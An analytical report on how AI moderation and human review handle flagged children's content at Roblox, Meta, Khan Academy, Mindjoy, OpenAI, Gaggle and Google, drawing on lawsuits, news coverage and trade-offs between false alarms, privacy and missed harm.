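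Roblox adds overturned decisions to its training data, so when a reviewer upholds a wrong decision, the child keeps the penalty and the software doesn't get the correction. However careful the reviewers are, appeals against penalties can only reveal innocent items that the software flagged, not breaches that it missed. Roblox looks for those breaches in user reports and in deliberate attempts to beat its filters.

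Sentinel has a similar loop, in which analysts' decisions update its collections of examples, so it should get better at recognising the kinds of grooming that analysts already see. A new kind that never raises the score won't reach them unless someone reports it. If analysts confirmed flags without much thought, their mistakes would be added to the examples.

Roblox trained its latest voice model on 250,000 hours of speech labelled by software and 29,000 hours labelled by people, but tested it separately, using only human labels. If the test had used the software's labels, the model could have scored well by copying the software's mistakes.

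### Meta's division of work

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published a similar plan, *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, on 19 March 2026. The company says it will move to "AI-first enforcement" only where AI has consistently done better than its existing systems in every test. Meta also compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a more demanding comparison than "humans at scale", because it depends on how well a good reviewer judges an item, not how many items a workforce can get through.

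People at Meta will continue to write the policies, train and check the AI, and make the most consequential decisions. Meta's examples are final appeals against disabled accounts and legally required reports to the police, both of which are hard to undo. With police reports, it can also matter legally whether a person has viewed the file. Roblox's rule assigns appeals in general to human reviewers, whereas Meta doesn't promise that a person will hear an appeal over a single deleted post, which for a child might be a term's work.

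Meta reports that, in early tests, AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It doesn't give the number of items, the kinds of mistake or how much time the reviewers had. Adult sexual solicitation is also very different from ten-year-olds arguing about a game.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, replied within days. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and less distressing work for reviewers. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which children use constantly. They asked Meta to publish its test results and regularly audit the AI in actual use, so that people can correct and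 retrain it. They also wanted independent oversight of both human and AI moderation, because a company that has measured only its software doesn't know how good its reviewers are.

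## Khanmigo: flagged conversations sent to parents and teachers

Khan Academy, a non-profit that runs a free learning site, sends flags from its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to the child's parents or teachers. Reviewers at Scratch and Roblox, by contrast, work for the platform and have almost never met the child.

A chat with a tutor also differs from a comment because no other child sees it. A rude message therefore won't upset a classmate, but no classmate can report a worrying one that the software missed. What the messages reveal about the child who typed them matters most. About 12% of US teenagers have turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center figures published by Education Week. The figure covers chatbots in general, not tutors, but a child doing homework late at night may well confide in a tutor too.

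### From flag to email

Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* describes a system in which large language models and other tools check chats, with some human review. The system may flag swearing, sexual or mature content, bullying, references to self-harm, and threats, even joking ones. A flag can therefore mean that a child has misbehaved or that a child needs help. Khan Academy's rule of thumb for children is that anything they wouldn't say out loud in a classroom, especially in front of young pupils, probably doesn't belong on the site. This works for swearing, but a girl who has been cutting herself wouldn't tell the class either, and she is the child an adult most needs to hear from.

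Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* explains that when the software flags a chat, it automatically sends an email and a notice on the site to the adult connected to the child's account. A webinar summary, AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education*, mentions that a community support team manually reviews flagged chats from under-18s. Khan Academy's description does not say that the email waits for this review, so the review can improve the software but probably comes too late to stop a mistaken notice.

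Khan Academy acknowledges that the system sometimes flags acceptable messages because it puts safety first. Another help page, *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?*, also lists performance and cost among the design aims. Neither page gives the share of flags that are wrong.

A flag can also affect the child's access. Under Khan Academy's *What are the Community Guidelines for Khanmigo?*, the system may reject a message, and a child who breaks the rules can lose Khanmigo temporarily or permanently. There is an appeal form. The guidelines don't specify how many breaches lead to a loss of access or whether a person makes that decision.

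Skill Struck's *Why aren't students being locked out of the chat* sets out a clearer rule for another school chatbot. The software alerts the teacher and administrators but never locks a student out by itself. The company encourages educators to decide case by case whether the student should lose access, which leaves the decision to someone who can ask the student what happened. However, the AI doesn't answer a flagged message, so a student who types that he wants to die gets no reply from it while the alert waits in a teacher's inbox.

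### Who finds out

The recipient depends on how the child got Khanmigo and, on a school account, on what the child was doing at the time.

| Account and activity | Who gets the notice |
|---|---|
| Family account | The parent |
| School account, during a Khanmigo assignment | The teacher who set the assignment |
| School account, at any other time | The primary teacher of every class the district has synced |
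| School account, high-severity flag | The teachers above, plus any administrators the district has chosen |

The list of administrators who receive alerts is empty by default, according to Khan Academy's *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?*. If a district never fills it in, a message about suicide sent over the weekend reaches only teachers, who may not read it until Monday.

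Khan Academy calls the administrators' alerts high-severity, but the trigger is a high-confidence score from OpenAI's moderation tool. Confidence doesn't measure severity, so a pupil who copies out a stabbing from a novel may get a very high score, while one who types "I won't be here for the exam" may get a low one.

Teachers don't even have that rough signal, because all their alerts have the same format. Suppose a teacher gets 200 alerts in a school year, ten of them about self-harm, and has time to open half. If she picks at random, she will miss about five of the ten. With a reliable severity label, she could open those ten first.

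Besides the alert, parents can open a full transcript of every chat, flagged or not, with a red notice under the flagged ones (Khan Academy, *How do I view my child's Khanmigo chat history?*). Khan Academy tells children that adults can see their chats (Khan Academy, *What safety features does Khanmigo have?*).

Images are an exception because, to protect privacy, Khan Academy doesn't store them. The adult instead gets a detailed description written by AI. If the software mistakes a photograph of a rash in a biology worksheet for nudity, the teacher can't review that decision independently, because the only record of the image is the software's description.

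### What a parent or teacher adds

Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy asks Khanmigo how long it takes to die from poison. If his class is writing about *Hamlet*, the teacher who set the essay will recognise the question immediately. But she may also know that his brother died in the spring and that he has stopped handing in work, which would make the question more worrying. This is a good reason to send her the flags from that assignment, since a moderator who had only the chat wouldn't know about the essay or the boy's circumstances.

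Parents and teachers can also do more about a flagged conversation. A parent can sit with the child that evening, and a teacher can ask her at break how things are at home.

But someone who knows the child may still not know how to respond. A frightened parent may search a bedroom or take away the phone that a child uses to talk to her friends. Parents also see the software's warning before they read the chat, so automation bias is as much a risk for them as for a paid moderator. Parents may have no other flagged chats to compare it with and may not know how often the software is wrong.

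### When the notice goes to the wrong adult

An account link records who signed the child up or who teaches the class, but it doesn't show that the child is safe with that person. The cases below are hypothetical, based on the rules for notices rather than reported incidents.

A ten-year-old types "my dad hits me when I get things wrong", and the software flags it as violence. On a family account, the alert email goes to a parent, who may be the father. On a school account, it goes to a teacher, who can follow the school's child-protection procedure. But a parent connected to the school account can still open the flagged chat in the child's history. To protect this child, Khan Academy would have to redirect the email and also hide the transcript without leaving a suspicious gap in the history.

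Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl asks whether it is normal to fancy other girls, and the software flags this as sexual content and emails her mother. Her mother could always have read the transcript, but she probably wouldn't have looked through months of algebra to find the question. The email takes her straight to it, when the girl may not have wanted to tell her for another year, or at all.

A boy asks about the side effects of his epilepsy medicine, and the software wrongly flags it as a question about drug misuse. Because he isn't working on an assignment, the notice goes to the primary teacher of every synced class. If he has six such teachers, they may all learn about his illness.

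Telling several teachers can make it more likely that someone follows up. If each teacher has an even chance of following up, and they act independently, the chance that nobody does is 50% with one teacher, 25% with two and under 2% with six. The benefit shrinks with each added teacher and is very small by the sixth, but the boy loses some privacy each time. The teachers also may not act independently, since each can assume that another has dealt with it.

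Notices may also stop children from asking questions. Khan Academy is right to warn them that adults can read their chats, because secret monitoring would be worse, but the children with the most to fear from an adult have the strongest reason to stay silent. If flags about self-harm fell by half, Khan Academy couldn't tell from the count whether fewer children were in distress or fewer were willing to type about it.

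### Mindjoy: different rules for different ages

Mindjoy, an AI learning platform for schools, lets each organisation choose how much children may discuss. Mindjoy's *Moderation* describes three policies. The strict policy, for primary schools, blocks even factual questions about sex, including biology and health. The moderate policy, for high schools, allows educational discussion of sexual health and historical violence. The lenient policy, for adults and universities, focuses on severe harms such as credible threats.

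The policy also affects who finds out what a child has asked. Under Strict, a ten-year-old's question about her first period may be blocked, and her teacher then gets an email with a link to the conversation. Under Moderate, the same question would probably be answered without anyone being notified. A platform can therefore reduce the harm from notices by forbidding fewer topics, which leads to fewer disclosures, without changing who receives them. But each organisation has a single policy, so a school with pupils aged 5 to 18 must either block a sixteen-year-old's biology question or apply the high-school rules to a six-year-old. Mindjoy hopes to allow approved exceptions in future.

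When Mindjoy can't process a student's message, it immediately names the rule that applies, but a child who has just mentioned self-harm needs more than that.

Mindjoy describes the teacher as the human in the loop. When the issue is severe, such as self-harm or violence, the software also alerts Mindjoy's staff, who may contact the teacher directly in critical cases. A phone call helps if the teacher hasn't read the email. Because the software has already notified the teacher by then, the staff can make the warning more urgent but can't withhold it or send it to someone else instead.

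### OpenAI: a trained reviewer before the parent

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said that if the company's systems detected possible self-harm by a teenager using ChatGPT, a small team of specially trained people would first review the situation, then contact the parents if they saw signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that some alarms would be false, and preferred that to staying silent.

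That was still the procedure in late October 2026. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* confirms that trained reviewers evaluate serious self-harm concerns before a parent is notified. They do the same for signs of disordered eating, a category OpenAI added in August (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). OpenAI does not clearly promise the same review for violence. Since July, it has also told parents when it bans a linked teenager over violent threats or acts (Engadget, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked*), but its help page says the review process for these cases "may differ".

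Parents also learn much less than they do from Khan Academy. The notice briefly describes the type of concern, but parents can't read the conversation or any other chat. This protects the privacy of a teenager who wrote about her sexuality before saying that she feels hopeless. However, it also prevents her parents from checking the reviewer's judgement. If the chat was a draft of a short story, they will find out only by asking her.

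Independent testers found that ChatGPT's alerts seldom arrived. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes tests in which adults posing as teenagers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. According to Raj, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, these chats lasted from five minutes to an hour, and no alert arrived within an hour. Several weeks of broader testing produced four alerts, some of them hours or days after the first mention of a crisis.

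OpenAI disputed the findings. It told the L.A. Times that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). It told the testers that accounts need to have been linked for about three hours, and they replied that some of theirs had been linked for longer.

Only accounts with weeks of sensitive chats produced alerts, so Common Sense Media suspects that the system depends more on a user's history than on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but a tester who sees only whether an alert arrives can't tell where the process stopped. The software may not have flagged the chats, the reviewers may have decided against telling a parent, or the cases may still have been in a queue. Each would need a different fix. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community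 Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. It would help if the report included the number of cases reviewed, the share that led to a notice and the time each took.

The alerts also cover only teenagers whose parents have linked an account. California's Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027, requires parental alerts. The law is named after a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

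### Notify at once, or ask someone first

An automatic notice is fast and needs no staff. A trained reviewer spares many families a false alarm but takes time, and will sometimes wrongly decide not to send a notice.

Suppose software flags 1,000 chats, and an adult needs to know about 50 of them. If every flag automatically sends a notice, adults are notified about all 50 but also get 950 unnecessary notices. Suppose instead that a reviewer checks the flags first and passes on 45 of the 50, plus 50 of the other 950. This prevents 900 unnecessary notices but leaves five children without help, so 180 unnecessary notices are prevented for each child missed.

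Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the 180 notices contain. If they are about swearing, they are a nuisance, but few people would leave a suicidal child without help to avoid them. If many of them reveal a child's sexuality or illness, the answer is less obvious. Delay matters too, because even a correct decision may come too late if it takes two days. It therefore makes sense to handle different kinds of flag differently. Teachers can get automatic notes about swearing, while a trained person, available at all hours, reviews disclosures about abuse or self-harm.

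The calculation also assumes that telling an adult helps, which is false for the boy whose father hits him. Somebody has to decide whom to tell in his case, and none of these companies describes a procedure for that. Khan Academy's software picks the recipient by account type. Mindjoy's staff contact the responsible educator. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether to send a notice, but it goes to the linked parent, and a teenager can link to only one parent at a time. A reviewer who suspected that the parent was the danger would need another adult to call, such as a school's child-protection lead, and a way to hide the chat from the parent.

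## Gaggle: human reviewers between the software and the school

Gaggle, an American company that monitors pupils' school accounts, has human reviewers check what its software flags and contact the school instead of the parent. If nobody at the school answers and a child's life seems to be in danger, Gaggle calls the police. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) reports that Gaggle covers more than 5.8 million pupils in over 1,500 US school districts. Unlike an AI tutor, which can't flag anything until a child opens it, Gaggle's software scans whatever is in the school account at any hour, including diary entries the pupil never meant to show anyone.

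### From a school account to a phone call

In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) described how it handles flagged items. Software scans email, documents, calendars and chats for signs of self-harm, bullying, abuse or violence, using keywords and machine learning. A reviewer reads each flagged item with the text around it, and either dismisses it or passes it to a second reviewer, who decides how serious and urgent it is. If the item is worrying but not urgent, the second reviewer emails the contacts that the district has chosen, such as a counsellor or a principal. If someone seems to be in immediate danger, the reviewer phones those contacts. After three failed attempts to reach anyone, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

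The table follows the letter, though the last column is partly inference.

| Person | What they can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | The flagged item and the text near it | The child's name, any earlier alerts, and what the teacher asked the class to write |
| Second reviewer | The full context, and the child's name, grade and school when sending a serious alert | Any acquaintance with the child, and any way to ask what a message meant |
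| School official | The alert, a screenshot and the child in person | Suspected abuse images, which Gaggle doesn't send, and everything the reviewers dismissed |
| Police officer | What the school or Gaggle passes on | Probably most of the conversation |

For the first 72 hours, anyone with the link can open the screenshot without logging in, because officials often read alerts on their phones late at night. Links used to stay open longer. Newsday reported that one district in Washington state accidentally gave journalists access to almost 3,500 uncensored student documents, some of them about suicide attempts, while answering a records request.

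The software can also act before any official has seen the item. In Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district bought Gaggle in 2023, student journalist Suzana Kennedy asked for records of what the software had flagged. Gaggle blocked the school's reply, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025). Nobody explained why, but a list of flagged messages would contain many of the words the software looks for.

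### Twelve seconds an item

The first reviewer's decision matters most, because a dismissed item goes no further. For *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*, Keierleber (2022) interviewed eight former Gaggle moderators about how reviewers made that decision. As many as 600 contractors did the first review, for $10 an hour. Their training was a slideshow and an online quiz, and none of those interviewed had worked in school safety or mental health. By contrast, about two dozen Gaggle employees had several weeks of training.

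Moderators felt pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Megan Waskiewicz, who sometimes worked from the top of the bleachers during her child's basketball games, said, "In all honesty I was sort of half-assing it."

Another contractor was glad to see harmless chatter, because he could clear it quickly and spend longer on conversations that needed it. Suppose a reviewer handles 300 items in an hour and 291 of them take ten seconds each. That leaves about 77 seconds for each of the other nine. This is a sensible way to work, but the reviewer has to recognise those nine within a few seconds, and even 77 seconds is short for a long chat between two unhappy teenagers.

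Working quickly probably makes these reviewers more likely to dismiss flags. Conor Scott, who did the job while at college, said that 99% of what the software flagged was innocuous, such as sunsets and essays about the Second World War. A reviewer who has just cleared a hundred false alarms may trust the software too little and dismiss a real suicide note. This is the opposite of automation bias, which usually means trusting a machine too much.

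Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that some people don't make decisions quickly and may not suit the job. A spokeswoman said that contractors were only the "very, very first pass" and sent on anything doubtful. That is a good rule if 12 seconds is long enough to notice a doubt. The senior staff who received those items could also disagree about them. Molly McElligott, a former employee, said that managers called her overdramatic when she raised a possible inappropriate relationship between a child and an adult. Her account doesn't establish who was right. Patterson acknowledged grey areas but said they aren't the most urgent cases.

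Gaggle said its contractors saw small snippets without identifying details, but former contractors remembered seeing long chat logs, nude photographs and sometimes names. Hiding names protects children's privacy and may reduce bias, but then a reviewer can't tell whether a worrying message is the same child's third in a month.

If a reviewer earns $10 an hour and checks 300 items an hour, each first review costs about 3 cents in pay. If each item took a full minute, it would cost about 17 cents. Gaggle typically charged less than $6 per pupil a year in 2021, and Patterson said that using contractors kept the price affordable for schools with small budgets. Pay and review speed may have changed since.

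### What the 3% and the two-thirds measure

In *Unlocking Student Safety*, a post on Gaggle's own website, McIntosh-Goldman (2025) reports that the company's reviewers sent alerts for less than 3% of the content its AI flagged during part of the 2024–25 school year. According to the post, software alone would have sent 40 times as many alerts.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

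Both figures can be right. The first measures the share of the software's flags that reviewers removed, and the second measures the share of the remaining alerts that were real concerns. If Gaggle's overall rate held in Lawrence, the 1,200 alerts came from at least 40,000 flags. The reviewers would have dismissed at least 38,800 of those and still sent the school two false alarms for every real concern.

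Even together, the two figures don't show whether the reviewers chose well. Here are three invented possibilities, each with 40,000 flags, 1,200 alerts and 400 real concerns among the alerts.

| Share of flags that were real concerns | Real concerns flagged | Real concerns sent to the school | Real concerns dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05% | 420 | 400 | 20 |
| 2% | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 33% | 13,333 | 400 | 12,933 |

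In the last row, the reviewers do no better than if they had picked alerts at random, which is hard to believe given how much harmless material the moderators remembered. The first two rows are both plausible, but they describe very different services, with reviewers missing about one flagged child in twenty in one and half in the other. The table leaves out children whose messages the software never flagged.

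To estimate how many threats were missed, somebody would have to reread a random sample of the items reviewers dismissed and another of the items the software did not flag. In 2021 Gaggle said that after 30 days it deleted data that showed no threat of harm. This is good for privacy, but if a pupil attempted suicide two months after a reviewer dismissed her message, nobody could reread it to find the mistake.

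The software may not reveal such mistakes either. Gaggle trained it on about 45 million items that its own reviewers had labelled, then tested it on another 25 million labelled items. If the same reviewers labelled both sets and tended to dismiss indirect remarks about suicide, software that missed those remarks would still score well.

The school's judgements are imperfect too. A suicidal boy may tell the assistant principal questioning him that he was joking, and the school may then record a non-issue. An alert that really is a non-issue can also burden the child. Lawrence staff questioned one girl over the words "I wanted to kill", which came from an email asking her grandmother to kill a fly.

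### Photographs that the school couldn't check

In 2024, Lawrence High School administrators called in several art, journalism and photography students and, according to the students' lawsuit, accused them of uploading indecent images or child pornography. Security guards took Opal Morris out of class. She told the administrators that she had recently uploaded a photography portfolio, and they let her go. Morris later found that a portrait of two girls in tank tops had disappeared from her account. Gaggle had automatically deleted the flagged photographs, so students could show that a flag was a false alarm only if they had their own copies.

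If Gaggle was still following the procedure in its letter, the school knew that a suspected abuse image existed but didn't receive the image. There are good reasons not to send such an image around a school. But it meant the administrators couldn't check the accusation against the image, much like a teacher using Khanmigo who gets only a written description of a picture. They could still have asked the photography teacher what the class was working on before sending anyone to fetch a student.

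Published accounts don't establish whether a Gaggle reviewer looked at Morris's photograph before the software deleted it. If one did, human review failed to clear a picture of two clothed girls. If not, the software acted without review on the type of image for which a mistake is most humiliating. The district later had the settings adjusted to reduce false alerts, which may also have made the software miss more images it should have flagged.

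### A joke in Tennessee

One morning in August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested the girl that morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

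On its own, the message reads like a threat, so a hurried reviewer could reasonably have passed it on. The few lines before it make it look like an offensive joke, which is what her mother says it was. Somebody needed to read those lines before anyone called the police, and it is unclear whether anyone read them.

Tennessee had also made it harder for a school to use its judgement. A law passed that year required any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to the police immediately. The girl hadn't mentioned a school, but an official afraid of breaking the law had a strong reason to report first and let the police work out what she meant.

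Patterson said that the school hadn't used Gaggle as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment". His company gives early warnings and did not make the arrest, but it can foresee that some of the alerts it sends to schools in Tennessee will go straight to the police. It could at least put the surrounding conversation at the top of the alert and state whether the reviewer thought the message was serious.

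### Seventy-two psychiatric examinations

The school safety programme in Polk County, Florida, a district with more than 100,000 pupils, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary examinations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others.

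The examinations of these 72 children show only that somebody thought each child might be in danger. We would need to know what the clinicians found to judge whether the alerts helped or harmed the children. If the clinicians concluded that most were suicidal, the system was finding children in serious trouble, but if they sent most of them home the same day, it was putting many children through a frightening experience for little benefit. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

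Polk's one in seven also can't be compared directly with Lawrence's one in three. Lawrence is a much smaller district, yet it received more than ten times as many alerts a year. Polk's safety programme may have counted only the most serious alerts, or the two districts may have used different settings.

### What users value, and what researchers have found

One Friday evening, the principal of Keene High School received a Gaggle alert about a girl who seemed to be at risk of suicide. The school's student information system was down, so he hurried to the school with the assistant principal and the chief of police to find her parents' contact details on paper. They reached her mother, who found the girl about to swallow a bottle of pills. The principal believed the girl would have died without the alert, because her mother had no idea how badly she was struggling.

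Gaggle included this story and others in its letter to the senators. In New York state, Gaggle intercepted explicit videos that a man was trying to email to an 11-year-old girl, and police found that he had been grooming several other children. Susan Enfield, a superintendent near Seattle, described an alert about a seven-year-old who was talking about self-harm. Lawrence officials, who had less reason to advertise Gaggle, said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

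The Keene case is hard to dismiss, even though a company naturally chooses its best stories. The girl's mother didn't know, the alert came at night, and waiting until Monday would have been too late. Several of the former moderators who complained about their working conditions also believed they had protected children.

Users also have a good argument for human review. At Gaggle's overall rate, software alone would have sent Lawrence more than 130 alerts a day, and officials with other jobs to do would soon have stopped opening them. Even a rushed first reviewer may therefore have helped the school notice the serious ones.

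Independent research hasn't yet established how often the system prevents harm. No independent study has shown that such monitoring measurably reduces student suicide or violence, Newsday reported, and a 2023 report from RAND, a research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. RAND researchers added in Time that nobody had studied how many at-risk students the programs miss, or documented what happens to students after an alert. The report still described the tools as one potentially useful way for schools to prevent suicide, according to K-12 Dive. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote it, pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors to respond.

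Monitoring may also discourage children from writing about their problems. Keierleber cites a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, in which more than half of students said they didn't share their true thoughts online because of school surveillance. Their caution may be justified. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate reported that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed a student to their family. The school board ended its trial of the software because it didn't think the benefits were worth damaging students' trust in adults.

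Many of Gaggle's competitors don't claim to have human reviewers. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, read the websites of 14 monitoring companies between February and June 2024. Only six (43%) reported having a human review team. The researchers counted Gaggle among the eight without a team, but Gaggle has described its reviewers at length, so the true number is probably at least seven. A website also can't show how long reviewers spend on each item.

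### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, alleging that the monitoring violated their rights to free expression and to freedom from unreasonable searches. By then Gaggle's contract was ending. According to Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, the district asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle, but didn't tell her it had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods. In November the students extended their complaint to the new software. The district then admitted the switch but denied breaking the law.

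In April 2026 the judge, Kathryn Vratil, dismissed claims against school officials over the questioning of the photography students. Bloomberg Law's *Kansas School District Officials Shed AI Free Speech Suit* explains that she relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from being sued unless they broke clearly established law. The students hadn't shown that the questioning was clearly unlawful. The dismissal doesn't establish that the monitoring itself was lawful.

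The students did better in a dispute over records. They had asked for documents about the switch, and the district wanted almost $13,000 to process the requests. Vratil ruled that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act and later ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees and costs. Such records matter beyond this case because monitoring companies don't usually publish their false alarm rates. The Associated Press could analyse Lawrence's alerts only because the district had recorded the outcomes and had to release them.

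Schneider (2026) reported in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that the case was still open at the end of September 2026, with a jury trial due in January 2027.

The students also allege that Gaggle outsources its reviews to third-party contractors. Gaggle has said that trained safety professionals evaluate flagged material, and its 2021 letter described a "highly trained content review team" without mentioning contractors. But the company confirmed to Keierleber, whose article appeared seven months later, that contractors did the first review. This supports the students' account of the review process, at least as it was in 2022, but not their claim that the monitoring was illegal.

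Lawrence Public Schools told families that "no data is shared with third parties" and that only designated district staff could see information identifying a child. A parent who read that would be surprised to learn that a Gaggle contractor paid $10 an hour might read her son's messages and perhaps see his name, even if Gaggle argued that its contractors count as part of the company.

Flagged messages from Lawrence's pupils may no longer go to an outside reviewer. O'Daffer and colleagues list ManagedMethods among the companies that don't report having a review team. That entry needs checking, because they list Gaggle the same way even though it has human reviewers. If the entry is correct, a school official is now the first person to judge a flagged message in Lawrence.

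## Reports of child abuse images: what the reviewer saw

The photography students in Lawrence had to answer to their school, but a company that finds what looks like a child abuse image in someone's account may have to report that person to the authorities. American companies report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline, and NCMEC passes the reports to the police.

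What a person at the company looked at before sending the report can matter a great deal, as two American cases show. In one, a reviewer looked at a father's photographs and mistook them for abuse. In the other, the software correctly identified abuse images, but nobody at the company had looked at them before reporting them. The police then opened the files without a warrant, and an appeals court threw out the conviction for that reason.

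### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed a painful swelling on his toddler's genitals. The New York Times, which reported the case in August 2022, called him Mark. Because of the pandemic, his wife booked a video consultation, and a nurse asked for photographs in advance. Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse* reports that Mark took them on his phone, and that his wife texted them to herself and sent them to the clinic from her own device. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered.

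Google's software flagged the photographs as possible new abuse images. Stratechery's *Rights, Laws, and Google* recounts that a human reviewer confirmed the flag and Google reported Mark to NCMEC. Two days after he took the pictures, Mark learned that Google had disabled his account. He appealed and explained his son's condition, but Google refused to restore the account.

Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police had a warrant for everything in Mark's Google account, including his messages, searches and location history. The investigator, Nicholas Hillard, concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address didn't work. Google had provided both, so closing the account had probably made it harder for the police to clear him.

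Mark learned of the investigation only in December, by letter. He appealed again, citing the police's finding, but Google permanently deleted the account after two months' notice, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. A father in Houston had a similar experience. Neither man got his account back, though one recovered some data that Google had given the police (Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*).

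The reviewer saw explicit photographs of a small child, one of which included an adult's hands. Mark was showing the doctor the swelling, but to a stranger the hands made the picture look worse. Kashmir Hill, the Times reporter, later saw the photographs and thought the decision to flag them was understandable. Hiding the software's verdict from the reviewer might therefore not have changed the decision.

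The reviewers would probably have decided differently if they had seen the nurse's request or the doctor's prescription. The photographs showed neither, and Mark's account may not have contained them. EFF, an American group that campaigns for privacy online, says that Google employees also went through all his photographs of family and friends. If so, they intruded further on the family without finding the evidence they needed.

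Google's report to NCMEC is easier to defend than its decision to delete Mark's account. Asking a user about an image before reporting it carries a serious risk, because a real abuser would have time to destroy evidence or frighten the child. That concern is much weaker once the company has made its report. When Mark first appealed, Google could have asked him for proof from the clinic. By the time he appealed again, the police had examined far more evidence than the reviewer had and had cleared him.

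Google told Gizmodo that its child safety experts review flagged content and consult paediatricians to help them recognise parents seeking medical advice, and that it restores accounts closed in error. A spokeswoman told the Times that the company stood by its decisions on both fathers. Google also said that it follows US law in defining abuse images, which makes it harder to understand why it gave so little weight to the police's conclusion.

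Google now says that people review every newly identified abuse image before the company acts on it, and that users can appeal twice. Mark also had a human review and two appeals. Google may now restrict certain services or issue a warning instead of disabling the whole account, which is a more useful change for someone in his position.

### Recognising a known image

Software is much more reliable at recognising an image that people have already judged than at judging a new one. It recognises images by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. With an exact hash, identical files always produce the same string, and changing one pixel produces a completely different one. An exact match is almost certainly the same file, but anyone can avoid a match by cropping the picture slightly.

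Other hashes tolerate small changes. A simple one shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid, then records a 1 for each square lighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, giving 64 digits. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three digits, and an unrelated picture in about 32. If the operator accepts up to five differences, the software will catch most resized copies, with a small risk of matching a different picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which is far more sophisticated, also finds near-identical copies, and Meta has used it since 2011.

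A match depends on the judgement of the people who put the image on the list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they share its hash with companies. Even so, matches can be wrong or disputed. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known abuse images, but manual review confirmed only 31 of them, according to EFF. The people who built the list and those who checked the files may have applied different definitions, so the other 44 were not necessarily all software errors.

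Even a correct match doesn't show why someone had the image. EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, which found that 75% had shared the material without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage or as a bad joke. A fourteen-year-old who forwards a video to a friend in disgust produces the same match as an abuser who trades it. The platform has to remove the video in both cases but shouldn't treat the two accounts alike.

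No person has already judged a new image, so a classifier has to estimate from the pixels what it means, and a medical photograph may look very much like an abusive one. Better image recognition wouldn't have enabled Google's software to detect that a nurse had asked for the photographs.

### Files that nobody at Google had opened

In June 2015 Google's software matched four attachments in Luke Wilson's email account to known abuse images. To build its list of known images, Google had employees trained by lawyers look at images and confirm which ones appeared illegal, according to Judge Marsha Berzon (2021) in *United States v. Wilson*. Google then stored the hashes of those images, apparently without keeping the pictures.

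The software automatically sent Wilson's four files to NCMEC, labelled only with a code for the child's general age and the type of act. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them. A San Diego police officer opened them without a warrant and described what he saw in his applications to search Wilson's email and home. Officers found a drive holding thousands of abuse images, including the original four. A federal judge convicted Wilson and sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

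The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a private person has already searched something and hands it over, the police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they need one to search further. The government argued that the officer had only confirmed what Google already knew.

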